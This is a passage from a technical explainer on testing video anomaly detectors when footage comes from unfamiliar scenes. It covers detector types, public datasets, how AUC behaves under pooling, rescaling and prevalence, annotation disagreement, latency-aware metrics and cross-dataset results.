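# Out-of-distribution testing of video behaviour detection systems

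## How video behaviour detectors work and what counts as an unfamiliar scene

A video behaviour detector is software that scores each stretch of camera footage by how likely it is to contain an event of interest, such as a fight, a fall, an intrusion or something unusual. Nobody can watch every surveillance camera all day, and nearly everything the cameras record is unimportant. *Street Scene* (Ramachandra and Jones, 2019) therefore describes the task as finding the unusual parts of a video and flagging them for a person to inspect. Most of the research literature calls this task video anomaly detection.

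Suppose a university trains such a detector on footage from one camera above a campus walkway. The footage shows people walking, and the security staff want alerts about bicycles, skateboards and carts. The detector is then moved to a railway platform, where the camera hangs lower and the light is artificial. People stand still for ten minutes and then all move at once, passengers pull suitcases on wheels, and sometimes a train fills half the picture. None of this interests the station staff, who want alerts about a person climbing down onto the track, which never happened on the walkway. More walkway footage cannot show whether the detector is useful on the platform, so it has to be tested on platform footage.

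### From footage to an alert

A camera delivers still frames, commonly 25 or 30 a second. The software shrinks them to a fixed size and passes them, one at a time or in short runs, through a neural network that turns them into features, a list of numbers summarising what the frames show. For instance, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used runs of 16 frames in *Advancing Video Anomaly Detection*, and one of their networks, I3D, produced 2,048 numbers for each run. Many detectors use a ready-made network of this kind. I3D had been trained to recognise human actions in general video, not crimes or accidents.

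A second stage turns the features into an anomaly score, where higher means more suspicious. If the score passes a threshold, the system alerts an operator, who looks at the footage and decides what to do. Someone has to choose the threshold, and a lower one catches more events but produces more false alerts. A threshold and its resulting hit rate and false-positive rate are called an operating point. Researchers usually put off choosing one by reporting AUC, which measures how well the scores rank anomalous frames above normal ones over all thresholds.

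### Detectors that learn only from normal footage

A normal-only detector trains on footage without anomalies and flags whatever departs from it. Researchers use different names for this approach. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025) call it semi-supervised in *The Evolution of Video Anomaly Detection*, Zhu and colleagues call it self-supervised, and Rashidi (2026) calls it unsupervised in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*. Its appeal is that normal footage is plentiful, so training doesn't require recordings of events such as robberies.

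Reconstruction error is one measure of how far a video frame departs from normal. *Learning Temporal Regularity in Video Sequences* (2016) used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The method sums the differences between each pixel's real and rebuilt brightness to get an error e(t) for frame t. The frame's regularity score is 1 − (e(t) − min e) / max e, where the minimum and maximum are taken over the video, so a badly rebuilt frame scores low. The method assumes that a network trained only on normal frames will rebuild new normal frames well and abnormal ones badly. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this assumption can fail. Even if an autoencoder rebuilds normal pictures perfectly, a shift of a single pixel can produce a large error; a loose camera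 bracket could cause such a shift.

Future-frame prediction gives the network a harder task. *Future Frame Prediction for Anomaly Detection* (2017) trained a network to generate the next frame, with an extra penalty for incorrect motion between frames, on the assumption that only normal events are predictable. Zhu and colleagues give the usual scoring rule, which starts from the peak signal-to-noise ratio, 10 · log10(M² / E), where M is the largest possible pixel value and E is the average squared error of the predicted frame. A tenfold increase in E lowers the ratio by ten decibels. The rule then rescales the ratios within each video so that the worst-predicted frame gets 0 and the best-predicted gets 1, and compares the result with a preset threshold, such as 0.8.

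That rescaling is easy on a benchmark, where the whole video is on disk, but on a live camera nobody knows the day's best- and worst-predicted frames in advance. Even a video in which nothing happens has a worst-predicted frame, which gets 0 just as in any other video. A threshold on a rescaled score is therefore relative to the video, and an installer cannot simply carry it over to a station.

A third method compares new frames with stored normal ones instead of generating pictures. In Rashidi's version, a ready-made network turns every normal training frame into features, and the stored features are the entire model. A new frame's anomaly score is one minus its average cosine similarity to the five nearest stored frames. If the stored frames show only the walkway, the score measures how much a new frame differs from the walkway, whatever the cause.

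This dependence on one place is partly deliberate. Ramachandra and Jones argue that the most common surveillance task is to learn what is normal in a particular scene, meaning what one camera sees from one position, and to find exceptions there. Their example is a patch of grass where people are not allowed to walk. A detector can learn this rule only from normal footage of that scene, in which nobody is on the grass. Footage from other cameras does not help, because people may be allowed on the grass elsewhere. A single model for many scenes cannot represent such a rule. However, Gao and colleagues warn that even a slight rotation of the camera can ruin a detector that depends on one scene.

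### Detectors that learn from labelled videos

Weakly supervised detectors are trained on examples of anomalies, but each video has only one label, which records whether an anomaly occurs anywhere in it. This avoids marking the start and end of every event by hand, which is slow and expensive. The usual training method is multiple-instance learning, which Sultani and colleagues brought to surveillance video in *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2018).

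*A MIL Approach for Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos from Multiple Camera* (2023) describes the procedure. The method cuts each video into segments, treats them as a bag, and scores each segment with a small three-layer network. Training takes one anomalous and one normal video, finds the highest-scoring segment in each, and pushes the anomalous video's top score above the normal video's. The standard loss is max(0, 1 − a + n), where a is the top score in the anomalous video and n is the top score in the normal one. If a is 0.6 and n is 0.5, the loss is 0.9. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the loss is zero only when a is 1 and n is 0. Two further terms favour few high scores, because most events are short, and smooth changes in score between consecutive segments, because footage is continuous.

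Normal videos give a more reliable training signal than anomalous ones. Every segment of a normal video is normal, so a high score there is certainly a mistake. In an anomalous video, the highest-scoring segment may be normal, as Zhu and colleagues note, and raising its score reduces the loss just as much. The loss also doesn't require the score to depend on behaviour. *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical training set with a video of a van exploding at a petrol station and no video of a van refuelling there and driving off. A network could reduce its loss by giving high scores to petrol stations, or to vans. Treating a place or background as the sign of an anomaly, instead of what happens there, is called scene overfitting.

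### Models that take instructions in words

A vision-language model is a network trained on large amounts of pictures or video together with text, so it can describe footage or answer questions about it. *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026) names LAVAD, VERA and AnomalyRuler as systems built on such models. Generally, one model describes the footage in words, and then a language model, or a reasoning step that follows a written prompt, judges whether the description is of something anomalous. For the railway platform, staff could write that standing still is fine and that a person below the platform edge is not.

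Gao and colleagues call the purest form training-free, since nobody adjusts the model's parameters for the task. It still depends on how well the rules are written and on what the model learned in its original training, and it needs a lot of computing power. Some other detectors that use vision-language models are trained for the task. VadCLIP, for example, uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and learns its prompts from labelled anomaly videos. Other teams fine-tune a large model on anomaly datasets, which Gao and colleagues say may overfit it to those datasets. Testers therefore have to check whether a "vision-language" detector has trained on footage like the test footage, because the label doesn't show this.

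### The public datasets

Most published tests use footage from a small number of public datasets. Zhu and colleagues compare all nine of the datasets below. The clip counts for the two UCSD sets come from ShanghaiTech University's *ShanghaiTech Campus dataset (Anomaly Detection)*, and those for Avenue come from its makers' page at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK). TIB, a German science library, lists the split for ShanghaiTech, and *Motion-Aware Feature for Improved Video Anomaly Detection* (2019) gives the official split for UCF-Crime. The NWPU Campus figures come from *NWPU Campus dataset*, by the dataset's makers, Cao, Lu and colleagues.

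| Dataset | Source | Scenes | Events | Training / test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD Ped1 | Campus camera over a walkway | 1 | Bicycles, skaters, carts | 34 normal clips / 36 clips |
| UCSD Ped2 | Campus camera over a walkway | 1 | Same as Ped1 | 16 normal clips / 12 clips |
| CUHK Avenue | Campus camera | 1 | Mostly staged: throwing things, running | 16 normal clips / 21 clips |
| ShanghaiTech | Cameras on one campus | 13 | Cycling, chasing, brawling | 330 normal videos / 107 videos |
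| UCF-Crime | Surveillance videos from the web | Hundreds of cameras | 13 classes, from shoplifting to explosions | 800 normal and 810 anomalous / 150 and 140 |
| XD-Violence | Films and web videos, with sound | No count | 6 types, mainly violence | 4,754 videos in all; one label per training video |
| UBnormal | 3D animation | 29 | 22 types | 268 videos / 211, plus 64 for validation |
| NWPU Campus | Cameras on one campus | 43 | 28 classes, mostly performed | 305 normal videos / 242 videos |
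| MSAD | Surveillance videos from the web | About 500 views | 55 types, including fights, falls, fires and floods | 360 normal / 120 normal and 240 anomalous; or 360 normal and 120 anomalous / 120 and 120 |

MSAD has two splits because normal-only and weakly supervised detectors need different training footage. ShanghaiTech's original training videos are all normal, so researchers must move anomalous videos into the training set before they can evaluate weakly supervised detectors on it. Two scores reported on ShanghaiTech may therefore come from different tests.

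Liu and colleagues point out that the recorded datasets and the animated one contain both normal and anomalous video of the same scene. UCF-Crime, XD-Violence and MSAD do not, which is why the petrol-station shortcut works on them.

### What changes when the scene changes

An in-distribution test uses footage from the same sources as the training footage. Avenue's test footage comes from the same camera as its training footage. UCF-Crime's test videos come from the same web collection as its training videos, but Liu and colleagues observe that they show different scenes. A detector that scores well on UCF-Crime's in-distribution test has therefore already handled some new places, but the collectors, the sort of web video and the list of 13 event classes were the same as in training.

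An out-of-distribution test uses footage that differs from the training footage in a stated way. The difference has to be stated because "a new camera" could mean one on the same campus or one in a warehouse. Zhu and colleagues make this distinction by using "scenario" to mean a kind of place, such as a mall, a highway or a car park. MSAD has 14 scenarios. Detectors usually show a generalisation gap, which is the in-distribution score minus the out-of-distribution score for the same detector on the same metric.

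A scene can differ from the training footage in at least four ways, which call for different responses. The most obvious is appearance, which includes camera angle, resolution, light and weather. Appearance can change even if nobody touches the camera. *ADOC*, a dataset of 24 continuous hours from one campus camera, includes one person riding a bike by day and another at night, and a detector that works from pixels receives very different input in the two cases.

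Normal activity can change while the picture quality stays the same. A car park has less movement than a crowded street, as Zhu and colleagues point out, and a mall is busier than a university avenue. People on the railway platform stand still and then rush for the doors, which never happened in the walkway footage. Additional footage of normal activity on the platform would supply the missing examples.

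When the definition of the event changes at a new site, no amount of normal footage from the old site helps, and someone at the new site has to define what counts. In Ramachandra and Jones's Street Scene dataset, a cyclist in the bike lane is normal, but a cyclist on the sidewalk is an anomaly, as is a pedestrian who turns round and walks back. In ShanghaiTech, cycling is an anomaly. To isolate this problem, Cao and colleagues built a variant of ShanghaiTech in which cycling is normal in scene 01, where the training videos include it, and anomalous in every other scene. When the labels of two datasets disagree like this, a low score may reflect the disagreement more than the detector's ability to recognise a bicycle.

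Prevalence, the share of footage that contains an event, is the easiest change to overlook because it isn't visible in the picture. Rashidi counted anomalous frames as 82% of the Ped2 test set, 56% of Ped1, 24% of Avenue and about 6% of a sample of ShanghaiTech. Frame counts from Cao and colleagues give 17% for NWPU Campus. The figure for a working railway platform is presumably far lower than all of these. A change in prevalence alone doesn't alter any frame's score, but it does alter precision, the share of alerts that are correct, and therefore the operator's workload.

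The move from walkway to platform involves all four at once. If the detector then performs badly, station staff cannot tell from the result alone whether to adjust the camera, collect local footage, rewrite the list of events or change the threshold.

### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

The same literature also uses "out-of-distribution" for single samples. Salehi and colleagues survey methods for detecting inputs unlike the training data, and Zhu and colleagues note that much work on video treats anomalies as outliers from normal footage. In that sense, a cyclist on the Ped2 walkway, which the detector is meant to find, is an out-of-distribution sample. The test is still in-distribution because the camera, the walkway and the definition of normal are the same as in training.

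In an out-of-distribution test, the setting changes, so both normal and anomalous frames differ from the training footage. For the walkway detector, an empty platform at noon is as new as a person on the track. Rashidi asks whether a frame from a new scene is unfamiliar in a way that still separates normal from anomalous. A detector trained only on normal footage gives each frame a single score, which can rise for an unfamiliar roof as well as for a trespasser.

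## What AUC measures and how to read it when the scene changes

Frame-level AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For example, a test set might contain four normal frames that score 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and four anomalous frames that score 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8. At a threshold of 0.7, the detector flags two anomalous frames and no normal ones, so the hit rate is 0.5 and the false-positive rate is 0. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 adds two false positives, so both rates are 0.5. At 0.3, the detector flags all four anomalous frames and the false-positive rate stays at 0.5. At 0.1, it flags every frame.

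The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. In this example the curve has a height of 0.5 over the left half of the plot and 1 over the right half, so the area under it is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75.

Counting pairs of frames gives the same number. Whenever the falling threshold passes a normal frame, the curve moves one step to the right. Its height at that step is the share of anomalous frames that score higher than this normal frame. The area averages those heights over all the normal frames, which makes it the chance that a random anomalous frame outscores a random normal one:

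AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ · P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the score of the anomalous frame and s⁻ is the score of the normal frame, and a tie counts as half. The anomalous frames at 0.3 and 0.4 each score higher than two of the four normal frames, and those at 0.7 and 0.8 each score higher than all four. The anomalous frame therefore scores higher in 12 of 16 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.75.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the walkway detector moves to the railway platform and every score rises by 0.3, the rise doesn't change its AUC there, but a threshold chosen on the walkway may now flag almost every frame. A good AUC at a new site therefore doesn't show that the old threshold still works there.

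### Values at and below 0.5

An AUC of 0.5 means that anomalous frames score higher than normal ones as often as they score lower. This doesn't mean the scores are random. For example, a detector that ranks frames perfectly on one camera and exactly backwards on another has an average AUC of 0.5 across the two.

An AUC below 0.5 means that normal frames tend to score higher than anomalous ones. This happened in several of Rashidi's cross-dataset tests, which had an average AUC of 0.499. Rashidi suggests that the detector learned the background of its training scene, so normal frames from the new scene look anomalous to it. This explanation is incomplete, because raising every score equally would leave the AUC unchanged. Some normal frames must look less like the training scene than the anomalous frames do. For instance, in a test set with many scenes, the least familiar backgrounds might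 contain few anomalies.

Reversing a detector's scores turns an AUC of x into 1 − x, but an installer would need labelled anomalies from the new site to know whether to reverse them. One of Rashidi's detectors, trained on Ped1 with features from the image network DINOv2, scored 0.688 on Ped1, 0.564 on Ped2, 0.436 on Avenue and 0.380 on ShanghaiTech. Reversing its scores would raise the last two results to 0.564 and 0.620 but lower the first two to 0.312 and 0.436. The reversed detector would also make little sense as a product, because it would send alerts when the platform looked most like the walkway. Reversal would make equally little sense for PEL, a weakly supervised detector whose AUC fell to 0.16 when Liu and colleagues swapped the normal and anomalous scenes.

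### Pooling footage from several cameras

Suppose the eight frames came from two cameras. Camera A's normal frames scored 0.1 and 0.2 and its anomalous frames 0.3 and 0.4. Camera B's normal frames scored 0.5 and 0.6 and its anomalous frames 0.7 and 0.8. The AUC for each camera is 1, but the pooled AUC is 0.75 because A's anomalous frames score lower than B's normal frames, which makes four of the 16 comparisons wrong.

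No single threshold works for both cameras. A threshold of 0.25 is perfect for A but flags every frame from B, and 0.65 is perfect for B but misses everything on A. If the installer can set a threshold for each camera, this detector makes no mistakes. If the product has one threshold for the whole site, the pooled figure describes its performance more accurately.

Papers call the pooled figure micro AUC. *An Attribute-based Method for Video Anomaly Detection* (2022) defines macro AUC as the average of the individual videos' AUCs. Its method scored 93.3% micro and 96.2% macro on Avenue, so the choice can matter even when all the footage comes from one camera. *Spatio-temporal predictive tasks for abnormal event detection in videos* (2022) notes that many papers don't specify which one they used. A per-camera AUC, which differs slightly from both, pools all the clips from one camera and suits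 a threshold that staff set once for that camera.

Song and Lee (2026), in *Look Inside Each Video*, split micro AUC into two parts exactly:

micro AUC = w · within-video AUC + (1 − w) · cross-video AUC

The weight w is the share of anomalous–normal pairs in which both frames come from the same video. If video i has aᵢ anomalous and nᵢ normal frames, and the whole test set has A anomalous and N normal frames, then w = Σ aᵢnᵢ / (A · N). If each camera in the example counts as one video, w is 8/16, the within-video AUC is 1 and the cross-video AUC is 0.5, so the overall AUC is again 0.75.

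In real test sets, w is much smaller. Song and Lee calculated 6.8% for Ped2, 5.1% for Avenue, 0.388% for UCF-Crime and 0.071% for XD-Violence. On UCF-Crime, if a detector's cross-video comparisons stayed the same, improving from guessing to perfectly locating the event within each video would raise its micro AUC by at most 0.19 percentage points.

Pooling lowered the AUC in the two-camera example, but it can raise the AUC a lot on the weakly supervised benchmarks, where many test videos contain no anomaly. Suppose a detector gives 1 to every frame of any video that contains an anomaly and 0 to every frame of the others, so its scores don't show when the anomaly happens. It ranks every anomalous frame above every normal frame, except for ties with the normal frames in videos that contain an anomaly. If those normal frames make up a share q of all normal frames, the AUC is 1 − q/2. On the weakly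 supervised split of ShanghaiTech, this is 96.3%.

That calculation uses the test labels, so Song and Lee also trained classifiers that give each video a single score. The best one reached an AUC of 97.18% on ShanghaiTech, against 97.74% for CLIP-TSA, a published detector using the same features. Within videos, CLIP-TSA had an AUC of 82.59% and the classifier had 50%, because it gave every frame in a video the same score. On UCF-Crime, the best single-score classifier reached 81.40%.

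A live detector has to rank the frames of one camera's stream. According to Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2026) in *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, a detector that has mostly learned to tell recordings apart may give constantly high scores on a camera whose scene resembles the anomalous training videos, and miss events on a camera whose scene doesn't. On UCF-Crime, they measured a pooled AUC of 89.44% for the DSANet detector but an average within-video AUC of 69.81%. Several detectors with lower pooled scores did better within videos.

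Such reversals are common. Song and Lee compared 180 pairs of detector configurations, and in 78 of them the configuration with the higher micro AUC had the lower within-video AUC. Yet only 10 of the 113 papers they surveyed reported macro AUC, and none of the 59 on weakly supervised detection did.

The problem is less severe for normal-only detectors on their usual test sets. Song and Lee replaced every frame's score with the average for its video. Across 120 runs of weakly supervised detectors, the median run kept 98.8% of its margin above chance in micro AUC. The same change lowered the AUC of TrajVAD-P, a normal-only detector, from 88.59% to 61.92% on ShanghaiTech. All 107 videos in that version of the test set contain an anomaly, so the best possible single score per video gives only 75.78%. The two ShanghaiTech splits therefore measure quite different abilities, and a generalisation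 gap measured across them would be hard to interpret.

Within-video AUC can't show whether a detector raises false alarms on an ordinary day, because a video without anomalies has no pairs of normal and anomalous frames to compare. Abdulaziz and Bondarev compared scores on normal footage alone, where a result of 0.5 would mean that a property of the recording made no difference. Depending on the detector, they got 0.56 to 0.71 for resolution and 0.17 to 0.47 for colour encoding. They add that the effect mostly cancels out in pooled AUC, because it also shifts the scores of anomalous frames. At a fixed threshold the effect remains, so replacing a camera with a sharper one could change the number of false alarms even if the camera's AUC stayed the same.

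### Rescaling scores within each test video

Rescaling prediction errors within each video also removes the mismatch between cameras. *Future Frame Prediction Using Convolutional VRNN for Anomaly Detection* (2019) does this with the following formula, where L(t) is the prediction error for frame t:

S(t) = (L(t) − min L) / (max L − min L)

Applied to cameras A and B, this turns each set of scores into 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The pooled AUC rises from 0.75 to 1 and a threshold of 0.5 now works on both cameras, although the detector itself is no better.

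A live system doesn't have those extremes in advance, so Doshi and Yilmaz (2020), in *Online Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, object to the label "online" for a method with this step.

Rescaling scores within each video also works best if every test video contains an anomaly. If a quiet camera's four normal frames score 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13, rescaling spreads them from 0 to 1, and a threshold of 0.5 flags two of them. *A Promotion Method for Generation Error Based Video Anomaly Detection* (2019) found that on Ped2 this rescaling produced strong anomaly scores in every normal video, and the detector's performance dropped seriously once the test included normal videos. The paper therefore used one scale for the whole dataset, on the grounds that most real applications include footage without anomalies.

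A live system can take its scale from earlier footage instead. Doshi and Yilmaz measured how far normal training frames lay from other normal training frames, and used a high percentile of those distances as the baseline. They also derived an upper bound on the false-alarm rate, e^(−ω₀h), where h is the alert threshold and ω₀ comes from the training footage, so an operator can choose a tolerable rate and solve for h. But the bound applies in the limit of a very large training set, and only if new normal footage follows the same distribution as the training footage. After a move to another site, the installer would have to collect normal footage there and recalculate the threshold.

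### Prevalence and precision

Prevalence makes no difference to AUC, which compares one random anomalous frame with one random normal frame. Precision does depend on it. If h is now the hit rate, f the false-positive rate and π the prevalence, then:

precision = hπ / (hπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose a detector has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. On a test set with 24% anomalous frames, as in Avenue, its precision is 0.216 / (0.216 + 0.0076), or about 97%. At a site where one frame in 10,000 is anomalous, a million frames include 100 anomalous ones, of which the detector catches 90. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal frames, so its precision is 90 / 10,089, or about 0.9%. The detector's AUC is the same in both places, provided that the normal and anomalous frames at the site are like those in the test set.

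For precision to reach 50% at the second site, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.00009, or one normal frame in 11,000. On a ROC plot, rates that low occupy a strip at the left edge too thin to see. The region left of a false-positive rate of 0.001 contributes at most 0.001 to the AUC, so two detectors with nearly equal AUCs can perform very differently in the only region where an operator could use them. *The Road Less Seen* (Acharya, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) recommends replacing the usual metric with two practical ones, which Song and Lee describe as measuring detection at specified false-positive rates.

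The proviso about "the same sort" also matters because a month of platform footage includes cleaning machines, school trips and snow, any of which may score higher than the normal frames in the test set.

### From flagged frames to alerts

The number of normal frames flagged per hour is roughly:

false-positive rate × frames per second × 3,600

At 25 frames a second, a false-positive rate of 0.01 produces 900 false alarms an hour from one camera. Rashidi counted false alarms this way at 10 frames a second, with the threshold set to catch 90% of anomalous frames. The median was 31,931 an hour over all tests, and 26,406 even when training and test footage came from the same dataset. An hour has 36,000 frames at that speed, so the overall median means the detector flagged about 89% of normal frames.

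Rashidi describes this as roughly nine alarms a second, but a practical system would not send a separate alert for every frame. A cleaner who walks through the picture for 36 seconds can account for all 900 flagged frames in the first example, and the operator should get one alert. If the same 900 frames were scattered one by one over the hour, they could produce hundreds of alerts. Running the detector at 25 frames a second instead of 10 would also multiply the number of flagged frames by 2.5, although the operator would see much the same events.

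Testers therefore have to merge flagged frames into events before they count alerts. Doshi and Yilmaz do this with a running total. For each frame, the system adds the amount by which the evidence exceeds the baseline, or subtracts the shortfall, but never lets the total go below zero. When the total passes the threshold, the system declares an event. It dates the start to the last moment when the total was zero, and the end to the point where the total begins to fall for several frames in a row, for example five. The total then resets to zero. Brief flickers in the score rarely trigger an alert, but the system also takes time to detect a real event.

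Merging flagged frames into alerts can hide a failure. If a detector flags 89% of frames, almost any merging rule will join them into a few alerts that last most of the hour, so the number of alerts per hour would look excellent. Test results should therefore also include the merging rule and the share of time the system spends on alert.

Hits need a similar rule, because a detector might flag only ten frames of a 20-second fight, and the tester has to decide whether that counts as finding it. Abdulaziz and Bondarev describe an event-based protocol by Rashvand and colleagues, which divides the time that the detected and annotated intervals share by the total time they cover. The protocol then counts the events that match at several levels of overlap. A small overlap may be enough for an operator who only needs a prompt to look at the screen.

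### Average precision and equal-error rate

Average precision (AP) is the area under a curve of precision against hit rate. It reflects false alarms more directly than AUC does, but it changes with prevalence. In the eight-frame example, precision is 1 at the two highest-scoring anomalous frames, 3/5 at the next and 4/6 at the last, so AP is 0.82. If the test set had ten copies of each normal frame, AP would fall to 0.57, but AUC would stay at 0.75.

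This makes it hard to compare AP across sites. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, a random scorer had an AUC of about 0.5 on every dataset, but its AP was 0.075 on UCF-Crime and 0.228 on MSAD. A detector could have a much higher AP on MSAD simply because anomalous frames are more common there. Liu and colleagues also found that AP implementations differ. Some interpolate between points on the curve, which can make the result too optimistic, and others don't.

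AP picks up some of what pooled AUC misses. When Song and Lee replaced each frame's score with its video's average on UCF-Crime, the median detector kept 92.6% of its AUC above chance but only 72.1% of its AP above chance. But on XD-Violence it kept 94.6% of its AP, so a high AP doesn't prove that a detector can find the event within a video.

The equal-error rate is the false-positive rate at the threshold where it equals the share of anomalous frames missed. Rashidi's average was 0.349 within datasets and 0.502 across them; guessing gives 0.5. The metric has the advantage of describing one operating point, but few sites would choose that point. Even an equal-error rate of 0.05 means 4,500 flagged normal frames an hour at 25 frames a second, and a precision of about 0.2% if one frame in 10,000 is anomalous. *Unmasking the abnormal events in video* (2017) leaves the metric out because abnormal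 events are very rare in realistic use.

For a new site, the most useful numbers are the hit rate and false-positive rate at a threshold fixed beforehand. Staff can combine these rates with their own estimate of prevalence to calculate precision, which they can't do with a published AP.

### Disagreement about when an event happens

All these metrics rely on correct labels for every frame. Liu and colleagues tested the labels by having annotators mark the events again in the anomalous test videos of UCF-Crime, XD-Violence and MSAD. They had four independent annotations per dataset, including the original labels and, for UCF-Crime, one set from another research group.

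Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators, is 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they agree on every frame. It was 0.51 for UCF-Crime, 0.64 for MSAD and 0.68 for XD-Violence. The annotators mostly agreed on when an event began. On UCF-Crime, the median standard deviation was 0.5 seconds for the start but 5.8 seconds (145 frames at 25 frames a second) for the end, because some annotators included the aftermath and others stopped when the action ended.

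When new annotators sorted UCF-Crime's anomalous videos into categories, they judged at least 30% of those labelled stealing, shoplifting or burglary to be normal. A person who carries a T-shirt out of view may be a thief or a member of staff, and the footage doesn't show which. Liu and colleagues left these three categories out of their later calculations on UCF-Crime.

This especially affects out-of-distribution tests, because a new dataset usually comes with new annotators. If the training labels include the aftermath of a fight and the test labels don't, a detector that gives the aftermath high scores, as it was trained to, will lose AUC.

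Liu and colleagues first proposed calculating AUC separately for each set of annotations and taking the average. They later dropped this because the annotations contradict one another, so no detector can average 1 and the highest achievable average is unclear. They replaced it with probabilistic AUC, which averages the labels instead of the scores. If three of four annotators call a frame anomalous, its label is 0.75, and flagging it counts as 0.75 of a true positive and 0.25 of a false positive. They rescale the result so that the best possible ranking gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

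AUC and AP also do not measure how late a detection comes. Liu and colleagues rearranged VadCLIP's scores within each anomalous interval, and AUC stayed at 0.900 and AP at 0.486 whether the high scores came at the beginning or the end. For a fall or a fire, that delay could determine whether help arrives in time.

Their latency-aware average precision, or LaAP, replaces the hit rate in AP with a value that is higher for early detections. For each threshold, the calculation picks flagged frames that are more than 16 frames apart. If Δ is a frame's position in the event, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, the frame earns:

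s(Δ) = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−7(2Δ − 1)))

This value is almost 1 at the start, about 0.9 a third of the way through, 0.5 at the midpoint and almost 0 at the end. In the video's weighted average, each frame counts half as much as the one before it. A video with no flagged frames gets 0. In the rearrangement test, LaAP was 0.783 when the high scores came first and 0.675 when they came last.

Liu and colleagues compared ten detectors on UCF-Crime, and the new metrics changed their order. The table shows six of them, with their rank among the ten in brackets. GlanceVAD and HolmesVAU were trained with more detailed labels than one per video.

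| Detector | AUC, original labels | Averaged AUC | Probabilistic AUC | LaAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlanceVAD | 0.937 (1) | 0.906 (3) | 0.902 (4) | 0.818 (1) |
| CLIP-TSA | 0.900 (2) | 0.913 (1) | 0.920 (2) | 0.695 (6) |
| HolmesVAU | 0.893 (3) | 0.912 (2) | 0.921 (1) | 0.800 (2) |
| PEL | 0.890 (4) | 0.886 (5) | 0.875 (6) | 0.727 (5) |
| VadCLIP | 0.889 (5) | 0.900 (4) | 0.908 (3) | 0.740 (4) |
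| MGFN | 0.820 (10) | 0.863 (7) | 0.868 (7) | 0.761 (3) |

GlanceVAD's clear lead in AUC disappears when other annotators' labels are included. MGFN ranks last of the ten on the original labels but has the best LaAP of any weakly supervised detector. The changes were smaller on XD-Violence and MSAD, where the annotators agreed more.

LaAP also has weaknesses. It depends on where the event ends, the boundary annotators disagreed about most, although taking the median of their answers helps. It also measures delay as a fraction of the event, so a detection a third of the way through earns about 0.9 whether the event is a ten-second fight or a ten-minute fire. In the fire, that detection comes more than three minutes after the start. Station staff who need to act quickly would want the delay in seconds as well.

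## Training on one dataset and testing on another

The easiest out-of-distribution test is to train a detector on one public dataset and test it on another, because the footage is already labelled. Doing this for every pair of datasets fills a train-by-test matrix, with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. The diagonal cells, where the training and test footage come from the same dataset, are in-distribution tests, and all the other cells are out-of-distribution tests.

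The matrix below, from an audit Rashidi published in June 2026, gives the frame-level AUC of a normal-only detector that uses features from the image network DINOv2.

| Trained on | Tested on ShanghaiTech | Tested on Avenue | Tested on Ped2 | Tested on Ped1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech | 0.686 | 0.486 | 0.714 | 0.540 |
| Avenue | 0.498 | 0.625 | 0.570 | 0.462 |
| Ped2 | 0.350 | 0.391 | 0.901 | 0.484 |
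| Ped1 | 0.380 | 0.436 | 0.564 | 0.688 |

Each row shows one detector's scores on different test sets, which give its generalisation gap. The detector trained on ShanghaiTech scores 0.686 there and 0.714 on Ped2, a gap of −0.028. The gap is negative because Ped2 is an easier test, on which a detector trained on Ped2 scores 0.901. Each column compares detectors on the same test footage. The Ped2 column shows that a site like Ped2 would lose 0.187 by using the ShanghaiTech detector instead of one trained locally. Most of the comparisons below go down columns, because a row mixes the effect of the move with the difficulty of the new test.

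### An audit of ready-made image features

Rashidi built this matrix for four image encoders (CLIP, DINOv2, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0), all used frozen, that is, without adjusting their parameters for the task. Each encoder turned a whole frame, shrunk to 224 pixels, into one list of numbers, and the anomaly score was the frame's distance from its five nearest normal training frames. Four encoders, four training sets and four test sets make 64 evaluations, of which 48 are out-of-distribution. Each encoder processed 95,564 test frames.

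The mean AUC was 0.704 on the same dataset and 0.499 across datasets. The cross-dataset results ranged from 0.340 to 0.714, and 20 of the 48 were above 0.5. Detectors trained on other datasets did worst on ShanghaiTech, where all 12 results were below 0.5, with a mean of 0.424.

Transfer also depended on direction. Averaged over the encoders, detectors trained on Ped2 scored 0.384 on ShanghaiTech, while detectors trained on ShanghaiTech scored 0.589 on Ped2. The average difference between the two directions, over all six pairs of datasets, was 0.113. The figures better fit the explanation that a detector trained on busy, varied scenes flags a quiet scene's normal frames less often than a detector trained on a quiet scene flags a busy scene's. Rashidi suggests the opposite. On Ped1 footage, training on ShanghaiTech's 13 scenes gave 0.560, against 0.507 for Avenue and 0.461 for Ped2. ShanghaiTech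 was also the best outside training set for Avenue. It was second only on Ped2, where the best was Ped1, which shows the same sort of campus walkway.

Of the four encoders, DINOv2 had the highest average when training and testing used the same dataset (0.725) and the lowest when they used different ones (0.490). Rashidi concludes from this that better features transfer worse. The evidence is weak, because the four cross-dataset averages differ by at most 0.021 and the ranking changes from one pair of datasets to another. With training on ShanghaiTech and testing on Ped2, for example, DINOv2 scored highest and CLIP lowest (0.447).

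To check whether the nearest-neighbour rule caused the collapse, Rashidi scored the same features in another way. This method summarises all the normal training features by their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and gives a test frame with features x the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

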